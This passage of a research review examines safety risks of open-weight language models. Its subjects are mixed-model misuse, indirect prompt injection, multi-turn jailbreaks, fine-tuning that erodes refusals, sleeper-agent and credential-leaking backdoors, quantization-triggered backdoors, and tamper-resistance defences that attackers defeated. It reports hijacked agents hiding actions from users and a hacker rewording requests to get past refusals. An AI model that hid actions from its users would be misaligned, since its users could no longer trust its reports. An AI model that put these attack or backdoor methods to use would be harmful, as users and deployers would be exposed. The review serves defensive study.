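An attacker can also combine a weak open model without safeguards with a strong closed model that has them. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, point out that many harmful tasks have some parts that are difficult but benign and others that are malicious but easy. The closed model can do the difficult parts without receiving a request it should refuse, and the open model can do the rest.

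The main experiment tested whether models could write working software with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus refused, and the open model Llama 2 70B was rarely capable enough, so each succeeded about 3% of the time or less on its own. Together they succeeded 43% of the time. The gain was smaller with Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, which succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with Opus. The exact rates are uncertain because GPT-4, rather than security experts, judged the results.

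Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define the attacker's gain from the strong model, which they call misuse uplift, as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

where r_attack(T) is the success rate on a set of tasks T when the attacker uses the strong model, and r_weak(T) is the rate with the weak model alone. They argue that most jailbreak tests can't measure this, because a weak open model or a web search is enough to solve the tasks. So they wrote 50 biology questions that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models usually refused. GPT-5 answered about 1% of them correctly when asked directly, and 19% under the best conventional jailbreak. When a small open model broke each question into innocent-looking parts, the pair got 51%. The questions were multiple-choice, so some of these answers could be lucky guesses, but the difference between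 the two attacks is large.

A mixed attacker can also use the closed model as a teacher. Kaunismaa and colleagues trained open models on a closed model's harmless answers about chemistry, then tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The training removed about 40% of the performance gap between Llama 3.3 70B and a closed model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Stronger teachers produced larger gains. Training on harmful answers would have improved the open model more, so the closed model's safeguards did limit the damage. The scoring method agreed with human experts on 88% of comparisons but detected only about half of the mistakes that the researchers planted, so the 40% should not be read as progress towards a working weapon.

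A closed model that refused every harmful request would not stop either kind of mixed attack. Brown and colleagues think the closed model's developer should instead look for patterns across each user's requests, though attackers can try to avoid this by switching accounts. Safeguards on the next open model would not help much either, because the attacker needs the open model mainly to comply with harmful requests, and older altered copies are good enough for that. Dealing with mixed attacks therefore falls mostly to the people who monitor closed models.

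### If open models follow within months

In the formula for misuse uplift, r_weak rises to about the level of r_attack once an open model can do a task well without help, and the uplift disappears. Safeguards on closed models therefore prevent misuse only on tasks that open models can't yet do. For any particular ability, they are useful only for the few months that open models take to catch up.

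Uren (2026) concludes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should worry less about guardrails on closed models and more about securing computer systems. Uren describes a modestly skilled hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten requests as violations, and the hacker got past those by softening the wording and insisting the work was authorised. Uren thinks the same person could now do as well with an open model running on a local machine.

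For ordinary hacking this seems right. Open models can already do harder work too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. But "moot" is too strong for the newest abilities. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. A software company can find and repair many flaws in six months, if attackers can't freely use the same closed model in the meantime.

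Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about AI systems that might try to seize power. If the leading closed models are safe, they would have about six months to warn people and plan before equally capable open models arrived. This depends on the closed models being safe, which the essay doesn't assume, and on people acting on the warning.

The value of the delay depends on what defenders can do with it. Six months is long enough to patch a lot of software but probably too short to develop and stockpile new vaccines. Robust closed models are therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against biological weapons, unless open developers also keep dangerous biological abilities out of the weights they release.

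## Which weaknesses threaten people who deploy open models in good faith?

Better training and filters can help deployers who want the safeguards to work, such as a clinic that runs an open model for its receptionists or a software firm that builds a coding assistant on one. Many of these deployers' problems also affect closed models, so Casper and colleagues leave ordinary safety training and content filters out of their list of open problems for open-weight models. But publishing the weights makes some of these problems harder to deal with.

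### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it read email, edit files or make purchases. Prompt injection is an attack that gives a model instructions its deployer did not intend it to follow. *From Models to Services* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, in which a user overrides the developer's instructions, from indirect injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the agent later reads. The victim of indirect injection is often the agent's user.

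The weakness comes from how language models take in text. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains that current agents generally combine trusted instructions and outside data into a single input without clearly separating them. The attack also works on assistants that look up answers in a company's documents. In an experiment described in *From Models to Services*, planting five texts per question in a collection of millions of documents produced the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

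*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In one scenario, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails, and a planted message instructed the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

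Every model was hijacked at least once. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the open Kimi K2 at 4.8%. The open models generally did worse than the Claude and GPT models, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did worst, is closed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

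The organisers then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models and two more. These attacks worked 53% of the time on the open Qwen3 VL, 51% on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. They worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that improvement is misleading, because the set included attacks developed on the older Gemini but none developed on the newer one. Still, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than whether it publishes the weights.

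In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those on leading US models to follow planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

That comparison probably favours the American models somewhat. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, while closed models such as GPT-5 normally come with whatever protection their developers' services add. The announcement was also openly political, and the US commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on foreign AI. But these reasons don't easily explain a twelvefold difference, and a company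 that runs the weights itself gets the same unprotected model that CAISI tested.

### Rehearsing on an identical copy

Attacks work much better when the attacker can tailor them to the target. CAISI tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After CAISI and its British counterpart developed new attacks for that model, the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

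An attacker with a copy of the company's model can do all this in private, so the share of attempts that succeed matters less than whether any attempt succeeds. In the competition, participants hijacked Opus 4.5, the best closed model, at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and DeepSeek V3.1, a leading open model, at least once in every scenario it faced.

In one respect, these results overstate what a real attacker could do. Competitors could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Even with a copy of the weights, someone attacking a real company would have to guess its private instructions and the tools its agent can use.

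Many companies also fine-tune an open model before they deploy it, but attacks developed on the original model can still work on the fine-tuned version. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested this on eight fairly small open models, with five fine-tuned versions of each. They used the original model to develop jailbreak prompts, without querying the fine-tuned version they would attack. The prompts worked on 62.6% to 89.0% of requests on average, depending on the original model, and compressing the fine-tuned versions made little difference. Methods that did not use the original model worked on less than 26% of requests in all but one case. The study tested harmful requests to chat models, so it supports the same conclusion about agents only by analogy.

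Keeping the choice of model secret would not help much either, because attacks on strong models often work on weaker ones. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 could also be hijacked on 88.8% of the tasks on which injections hijacked GPT-5. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 carried over to other models only 39.1% of the time on average. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models they tested, while none of those taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

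### Attacks spread over a conversation

A company that offers a public chat assistant also has to handle users who try to talk the assistant out of its safeguards. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a Cisco study, tested eight open models against such attempts. The team sent each model 1,024 single prompts. It also ran 499 conversations, typically of five to ten turns, in which an attacking AI pursued one of 96 harmful aims and adapted to the model's answers.

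| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversations that succeeded | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |

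Cisco describes the conversations as 2 to 10 times as successful as single prompts, but its own figures give ratios of 1.7 to 8.5. These ratios don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the two tests used different sets of requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, conducted the conversations and judged whether they had succeeded. Cisco warns that its results may include false positives and false negatives.

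Cisco sells AI security products, used one of them to run the tests, and recommends that companies buy this kind of protection. It tested no closed models, so the study can't show that open models are worse. Google's attention to safety may explain Gemma's low rate, as Cisco says, but Gemma was also by far the smallest model tested, and a model that struggles to follow a long conversation may be hard to steer towards anything.

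The general finding is still believable because an attacker who can adapt to each answer has an advantage over one who can't. Deployers should therefore test a chatbot with whole conversations, but they shouldn't rely heavily on Cisco's exact rates.

### Repairs, filters and permissions

The developer of an open model can train it to resist both hijacking and jailbreaks, but deployers benefit only if they install the improved weights. A company that fine-tuned the old version would have to repeat its training on the new one. Some developers don't fix these weaknesses at all. *Security Stress Test*, FAR.AI's evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a jailbreak posted on social media for the earlier V3.2 worked unchanged on V4-Pro.

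A deployer can add or update a filter without waiting for the developer, and can keep it private so that attackers can't download a copy to practise on. But filters and similar defences are often weaker than tests suggest. Chang and colleagues cite work by Milad Nasr and others on 12 defences. Many of these stopped nearly all of a fixed set of attacks, though attacks that adapted to the defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

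Limiting what the agent is allowed to do is probably more reliable. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions. For example, an agent that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it. If it lacks that permission, an attacker can't make it send email, however much they rehearse. But these restrictions make the agent less useful, and an agent that does need to send email remains exposed.

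### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. A company could train a model to answer questions about its products and end up with one that also answers questions about making weapons. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) credits this finding to a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues and to work the following year by Luxi He and colleagues, who found that some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others.

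In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning on harmless examples affected two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Training on 100 such examples raised the share of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 complied with from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. Extra safety training beforehand lowered both models' rates to 0%, but fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples still raised them to between 60% and 86%.

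In some of these tests, fine-tuning also damaged the model's general abilities so much that a company would presumably have noticed. Llama's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69% to 55% after 100 examples and to 28% after 5,000, where guessing would score about 25%. Qwen is more worrying because after 100 examples it had lost most of its refusals but less than five points on that test.

Many companies instead train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. This protected Llama well at first, with only 2.4% harmful compliance after 100 examples, but the figure rose to 44.8% after 5,000. This is probably the study's most relevant result for an ordinary business, because the model kept nearly all its general knowledge and would seem to work well.

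The damaged models apparently still detected harmful requests. Guo and colleagues found signs of refusal building up inside the fine-tuned Llama, but its last layers no longer turned them into a refusal. Replacing the final layer's activations with those of the undamaged model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This would explain why the damage is easy to repair. Ten examples of proper refusals brought harmful compliance back to 0% after the smaller fine-tuning run, and 50 were enough after the larger one.

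Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found in *TAMPERBENCH* that harmless fine-tuning made models more harmful with little loss of ability. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and searched for the training choices that did the most damage, so their figures are closer to a bad case than a typical one. Llama 3 8B averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning. One published defence reduced the score after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26 but did not change the score after malicious fine-tuning. A defence can therefore help honest users even if it does nothing against someone who removes safeguards on purpose.

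Screening the training data for harmful content doesn't prevent accidental loss of safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that the examples that do the damage are harmless, so they can pass through the filter. Guo and colleagues tried selecting the examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training. This sometimes reduced the damage, but harmful compliance still exceeded 50%. A test partway through training isn't enough either. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes cases in which a model stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly.

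The deployer is in the best position to fix this. It can test refusals after fine-tuning and, if they have weakened, add a few examples of proper refusals. Hossain and colleagues note that developers can't enforce protections during fine-tuning once they have released the weights, but an honest deployer controls its own fine-tuning and can apply those protections itself. A separate filter also helps, because fine-tuning the main model doesn't change the filter. If the developer releases new weights with sturdier refusals, models built from them may benefit, but existing fine-tuned models won't change.

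More research on why refusals are fragile would be useful, but deployers could get much of the benefit now if the companies that make fine-tuning software included refusal examples and a final safety test by default. These defaults would protect deployers who have never heard of the problem and are therefore unlikely to test for it.

### Hidden triggers

A deployer can also download a model that someone has deliberately poisoned. In the best-known demonstration of a backdoor, Evan Hubinger and colleagues built a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved helpfully in tests but harmfully when its prompt gave a particular year. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) explains that such models pass standard safety evaluations because the trigger can be ordinary context, such as a date, that the evaluation doesn't include.

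Agents make the possible harm more direct. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that its creators trained to send out login credentials when the system date was in 2026. On any other date, it worked normally. A company that tested this agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but the agent would have started sending out credentials in January.

Fine-tuning a poisoned model for a new purpose may not make it safe. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that several triggers can coexist in one model and survive further fine-tuning. One poisoned model could therefore pass its backdoor to every model built on it.

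The attacker also has to get someone to download the model. HiddenLayer, a security company, warns that a popular release such as DeepSeek-R1 quickly attracts many derivatives, and that attackers can upload malicious ones under names easily mistaken for the original. Some models also require users to let code from the download page run on their machines. HiddenLayer found nothing overtly malicious in DeepSeek's official code, but noted that this could change and might not be true of derivatives. Malicious code of this kind is a conventional security problem and can do harm even if the model's weights are sound.

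These backdoors are laboratory demonstrations. They establish that poisoning works, but not how often anyone does it to models that people really download.

### What scanners can find

Microsoft has built a scanner that looks for hidden triggers in a model's weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading open models. The scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context, especially if the attacker trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

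Thirteen clean models are also too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. If someone used that scanner on thousands of uploads and only a handful contained backdoors, nearly all its warnings could be false.

Another method, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases resembling a model's trigger, although none of them activated the backdoor. Such phrases could tell an investigator where to look, but only if someone recognised them as suspicious. Researchers have also trained simple detectors on a model's activations to recognise when it is about to misbehave, without knowing the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that these detectors separated harmful from normal behaviour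 almost perfectly in models built for the experiment. It is much less clear whether they would work as well on a backdoor designed to evade them.

None of these methods can certify that a model is free of backdoors. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* notes that triggers based on changing patterns, or on general features of the text, remain difficult to detect. A careful attacker would be likely to choose such triggers. Specialised training has removed some backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, but ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them.

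A deployer can avoid some of the risk by downloading from the original developer and checking that the files match the published ones, though this doesn't help if the developer planted the backdoor. Tracing where an altered model came from is a separate research problem. The host can remove a poisoned upload, but it can't fix the copies people have already made or the models they have built from it. Those people would have to learn about the poisoning and replace the affected models themselves.

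External checks can help if they examine what the agent does. *SilentCall* proposes checking the agent while it runs, which requires neither the weights nor the training data. In principle, such a check can catch stolen credentials leaving the system, whatever the trigger was. But *SilentCall* also cites work by Zhang and Pei in which agents sent out users' data disguised as ordinary searches, and two guardrail tools failed to stop them. A check that tests only whether a request looks normal will miss this, so checks also have to examine what data is leaving and where it is going.

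### Behaviour that changes when a model is compressed

Deployers often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, usually through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker could publish a model that behaved well at full precision but maliciously once a user quantized it. This is possible because rounding can turn two models that behave differently into the same compressed model. A host that scans only the uploaded version could miss the problem.

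Compression can also change a model's behaviour when nobody has tampered with the model. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, studied another compression method, which replaces large tables of weights with smaller ones. The compressed models were worse at protecting personal information that came up in conversation, and their predictions became less fair across groups such as race and sex. They were generally better at handling text altered to confuse them. The study used Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, so newer models may respond differently, but the mixed results suggest that deployers can't assume compression affects only quality.

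Whoever compresses the model has to rerun the safety tests on the version that customers will use. Filters and limits on an agent's permissions help here, as they do with other backdoors. If the developer repairs the full-size weights, someone still has to compress and distribute the new version, and the repair may not survive compression. Developers could reduce the risk by publishing compressed versions that they have tested, since many deployers would otherwise download one made by a stranger.

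## Can later training make safeguards hard to remove?

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for training a finished model further before release so that its safeguards are hard to remove. Some slow attackers down, but none that outsiders have tested thoroughly can stop someone who has the weights and tries a range of fine-tuning attacks.

A model's loss is a number that measures how badly it does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, so each training step moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Someone who fine-tunes a released model on harmful examples is reducing its loss on those examples. A defence has to leave the weights at a point where reducing that loss takes a long time or ruins the model.

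### Training against simulated attacks

Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, rehearses the attack before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, started with a model that already had an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round they fine-tuned a temporary copy on harmful material and measured how much of the blocked ability had come back. They then adjusted the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The objective is

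min over θ of λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_keep(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks used in training. L_TR is high if the attacked model has recovered the blocked ability. L_keep preserves ordinary ability, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. The second term is

L_keep(θ) = E[L_text(θ, x) + ‖h(x; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²]

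where x is harmless text and L_text is the usual loss for predicting it. The other part compares the model's activations on that text, h(x; θ), with those it produced before TAR training began, and penalises any difference.

Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the result of a long attack takes too much computation for a large model. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed change added to the weights. It calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

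The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss high, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the simulated attack and then came back down. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many possible next words when it read dangerous text. This eventually held the simulated attacker back for the whole attack.

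The tests used Llama 3 8B and multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge related to weapons and hacking. Random guessing would score 25%. The scores after attack are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | Score on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
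| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

These results are impressive, but the last column shows that the model lost about ten points of general knowledge. A developer would have trouble persuading anyone to use it. TAR also did much less to protect refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, an average of 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the protection was uneven against attackers who trained only an adapter.

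### Making harmful training damage the model

SEAM lets the attacker train the model but tries to make the result useless. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_u the gradient of the loss on useful ones, L_u. If an attacker takes a small step of size η to reduce the harmful loss, the useful loss changes by approximately

L_u(θ − η·g_h) − L_u(θ) ≈ −η (g_h · g_u)

When the two gradients point in opposite directions, g_h · g_u is negative and the useful loss goes up. Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at everything else. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, create this conflict by minimising

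L(θ) = L_unlearn(θ) + α · L_refuse(θ) + β · cos(g_h, g_u)

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and −1 if they are opposed, so minimising it pushes them towards opposite directions. L_unlearn moves the model away from harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and the damage has longer to build up. L_refuse trains the model to refuse, and it also helped preserve general ability. The constants α and β set the weight of each part. When the team left out the cosine term, attacks did little damage to the model's general ability, so this term seems to be what makes the model self-destruct.

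SEAM reduces a model's performance in ordinary use much less than TAR does. Llama 2 7B averaged 51.6% on four general tests without SEAM and 50.8% with it. An attack counted as successful if it raised the model's harmfulness score above 10% while its general score stayed above 30%. No attack in the main tests did both. The most intense one pushed the general score below 30%, which on some of the tests is close to what guessing would score.

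Some of the other results show that the claim that attackers face a choice between a safe model and a broken one is too strong. When attackers mixed harmful examples into harmless data, the harmfulness score reached 9.5% with no loss of general ability. In another test, which used kinds of harm that SEAM's training had not covered, the gentlest attack raised the harmfulness score to 11.7% and left the general score at 49.7%. That counts as a successful attack by the team's own definition. SEAM still helped, since the same attack raised the undefended model's harmfulness score to 27.1%.

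There is also reason to expect determined attackers to do better, because the approximation above holds only for a small step from the released weights, and the gradients change as the attacker moves away from them. SEAM resisted the few attacks that Wang and colleagues adapted to it. They left to future work attacks that pursue one harmful task while deliberately preserving the model's other abilities, which is presumably what a serious attacker would want. They also tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

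### Scrambling and disturbing activations

Circuit breaking works on the activations a model produces while it writes a harmful answer. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model with two losses:

L_break = max(0, cos(r(x; θ), r(x; θ₀))) for harmful text x

L_keep = ‖r(x; θ) − r(x; θ₀)‖ for harmless text x

Here r(x; θ₀) denotes the original model's activations and r(x; θ) the new model's. Minimising L_break makes the new activations on harmful text perpendicular to the old ones, so the rest of the network can no longer use them to continue the answer. The model may begin to comply and then produce nonsense. L_keep keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones. Training starts with most of the weight on L_break and gradually gives more to L_keep.

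This worked very well against the attacks Zou and colleagues tried. Across plain harmful requests and nine kinds of attack, the average success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the model's score for ordinary conversation barely changed. One of the nine attacks altered the activations directly, and its success rate fell from 91.2% to 8.7%.

None of those attacks involved fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers, 84.8% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the same model without them. This shows that near-total resistance to adversarial prompts can disappear after fine-tuning, though five attacks are too few to show that circuit breaking makes a model easier to tamper with.

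Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it disturbs them during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway. It resembles the older work on image classifiers, except that the small change δ goes into the model's activations and not into its input. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, split the model into a first part f, which turns text into activations, and a second part g, which turns activations into an answer. A simulated attacker looks for the disturbance that makes a harmful answer most likely:

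δ* = the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), harmful answer), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The developer then trains the weights to give the safe answer despite it:

min over θ of L(g(f(x) + δ*), safe answer)

The limit ε keeps the disturbance small enough that a model could withstand it. Fine-tuning also changes behaviour by changing activations, so a model that stays safe when its activations shift might need more fine-tuning before it becomes harmful.

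Sheshadri and colleagues found some support for this. They added latent adversarial training to two unlearning techniques, then briefly retrained the models on two examples of the text they were supposed to have forgotten. This recovered 59.9% of the score lost through unlearning, compared with 74.7% without latent adversarial training. That is an improvement, but a model that regains more than half of its lost score from two examples is still very easy to restore. The researchers called existing unlearning methods "surprisingly brittle".

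### Claims and outside tests

Developers report much better results for their own defences than outsiders find. Casper and colleagues write that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. The best result Casper and colleagues know of from outside testers is resistance to several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The difference in units exaggerates this gap. One step usually processes a batch of examples, so 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. Withstanding several hundred steps is also a real improvement on ordinary refusal training and unlearning, which attackers can undo within dozens of steps. But Casper and colleagues add that the defences that last longest tend to seriously damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

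*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) quotes an earlier claim that TAR resisted up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. Its own 1,000-step attacks on TAR recovered most of the blocked knowledge. The current version of TAR's paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps".

Qi and colleagues also tested representation noising, or RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. Its developers had reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Both defences failed, even though Qi and colleagues used the models each defence's developers had released and kept mostly to the kinds of attack those developers had said their defence could withstand.

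### How a weak defence can look strong

Sometimes repeating the original attack was enough to overcome a safeguard. The code for testing the RepNoise defence always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three attack strengths, the worst run left the defended model about as harmful as one with no defence.

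The same thing happened with TAR. Its developers had reported that two particular attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the highest score for each was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The developers' figures were within the range of these runs, so they were not misreported, but an attacker can also run an attack five times and keep the best model.

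Qi and colleagues also got stronger and more consistent attacks by switching to a standard implementation of fine-tuning and making minor changes to the settings. TAR seemed to work partly by making the attacker's training unstable, and routine adjustments were enough to stabilise it. If a developer tests a defence with only a few untuned attacks, those attacks may fail because they were set up badly rather than because the defence works.

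An average over many attacks can hide the few that work. TAR's developers originally reported an average over 28 attacks, and for biosecurity 20 of those were variations on fine-tuning with the same data. Adapter training largely broke the defence but accounted for only two of the 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 28% and two bring it back to 65%. The average is 30.6%, which looks like a successful defence, but an attacker needs only one of those two attacks to defeat it.

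A low test score may not mean that the knowledge is gone. An early TAR model scored near 25% when it was graded only on which answer letter it favoured. When Qi and colleagues changed the question format and read the model's full answers, it scored above 45%. A later version fixed this but was overly sensitive to harmless questions about biology.

Qi and colleagues suggest that developers describe a defence the way manufacturers rate burglary-resistant safes. One common rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover longer attacks or explosives. A claim that a safeguard survives a certain number of steps of specified kinds of fine-tuning would be similarly useful, if someone had tried hard to break the safeguard within those limits.

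Even a thorough set of fine-tuning attacks misses some ways of removing safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* found in May 2026 that simpler methods also defeat defences built against fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning alone is an incomplete measure of tamper resistance.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defences under the same conditions. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two attacks used fine-tuning on harmless data to imitate accidental weakening of safeguards, six used malicious fine-tuning, and one disturbed the model's internal activations while it was answering. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and five were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, including TAR, circuit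 breaking and latent adversarial training.

For each pair of model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 combinations of settings, for about 7,500 trials in total. The team then took the most harmful result that met a limit on lost ability. The attacked model's score on a broad knowledge test could fall by at most 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 50% had to stay at 45% or above.

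This limit prevents a badly damaged model from being counted as dangerous. Without it, the search for harmfulness lowered one Qwen model's knowledge score from 59% to 18%. That model complied with harmful requests, but its help would probably have been of little use. The knowledge test is a reasonable guide to other abilities, since when its score fell by 10% or more, scores for instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding usually fell too.

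All 21 models failed, each to at least one attack that met the limit and raised the model's harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack, a form of the jailbreak-tuning that Murphy and colleagues had studied, averaged 0.84 across the models. Ordinary malicious fine-tuning averaged 0.82, so an attacker would lose little by choosing this more familiar method.

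On this scale, called StrongREJECT, an automatic judge scores each answer for whether it complies and for how specific and convincing it is. A score of 0.74 therefore doesn't mean that the model answered 74% of requests, and a convincing answer can still be wrong. Increases on this scale correlated with increases on three other tests of harmful behaviour (0.54 to 0.71). These results are good evidence that the safeguards had stopped working, but much weaker evidence that the answers would help someone cause harm.

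TAR did best of the five defended models, with a worst-case StrongREJECT score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But TAR also cut the model's knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Some of that drop came from answers that weren't in the requested format, but more than half came from wrong answers. Since StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, part of TAR's apparent safety may come from the model being less competent.

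Those five defences came as finished models from the original researchers. Hossain and colleagues applied seven more defences themselves to three models of about 8 billion parameters. Four of the seven made almost no difference to malicious attacks on the two models already trained to follow instructions. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 7% and 9%, and those models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness after malicious attacks. TAR again helped slightly, but only on one of the three models.

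Adjusting a defence's settings helped against a much weaker attack, closer to what some of the defences were designed for. Booster, which looks for weights that resist harmful fine-tuning, lowered one Qwen model's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model still scored 0.41. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model and defence in that experiment still scored at least 0.82. These methods may therefore be worth using against a careless attacker, if they don't reduce general ability much.

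TamperBench tested mostly small models, although preliminary attacks on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.93, so size alone doesn't seem to help. It did not include SEAM, and it tested whether models refuse rather than whether they lack dangerous knowledge. Its search of 40 trials was modest, so a patient attacker could probably score somewhat higher.

### Why blocked knowledge comes back

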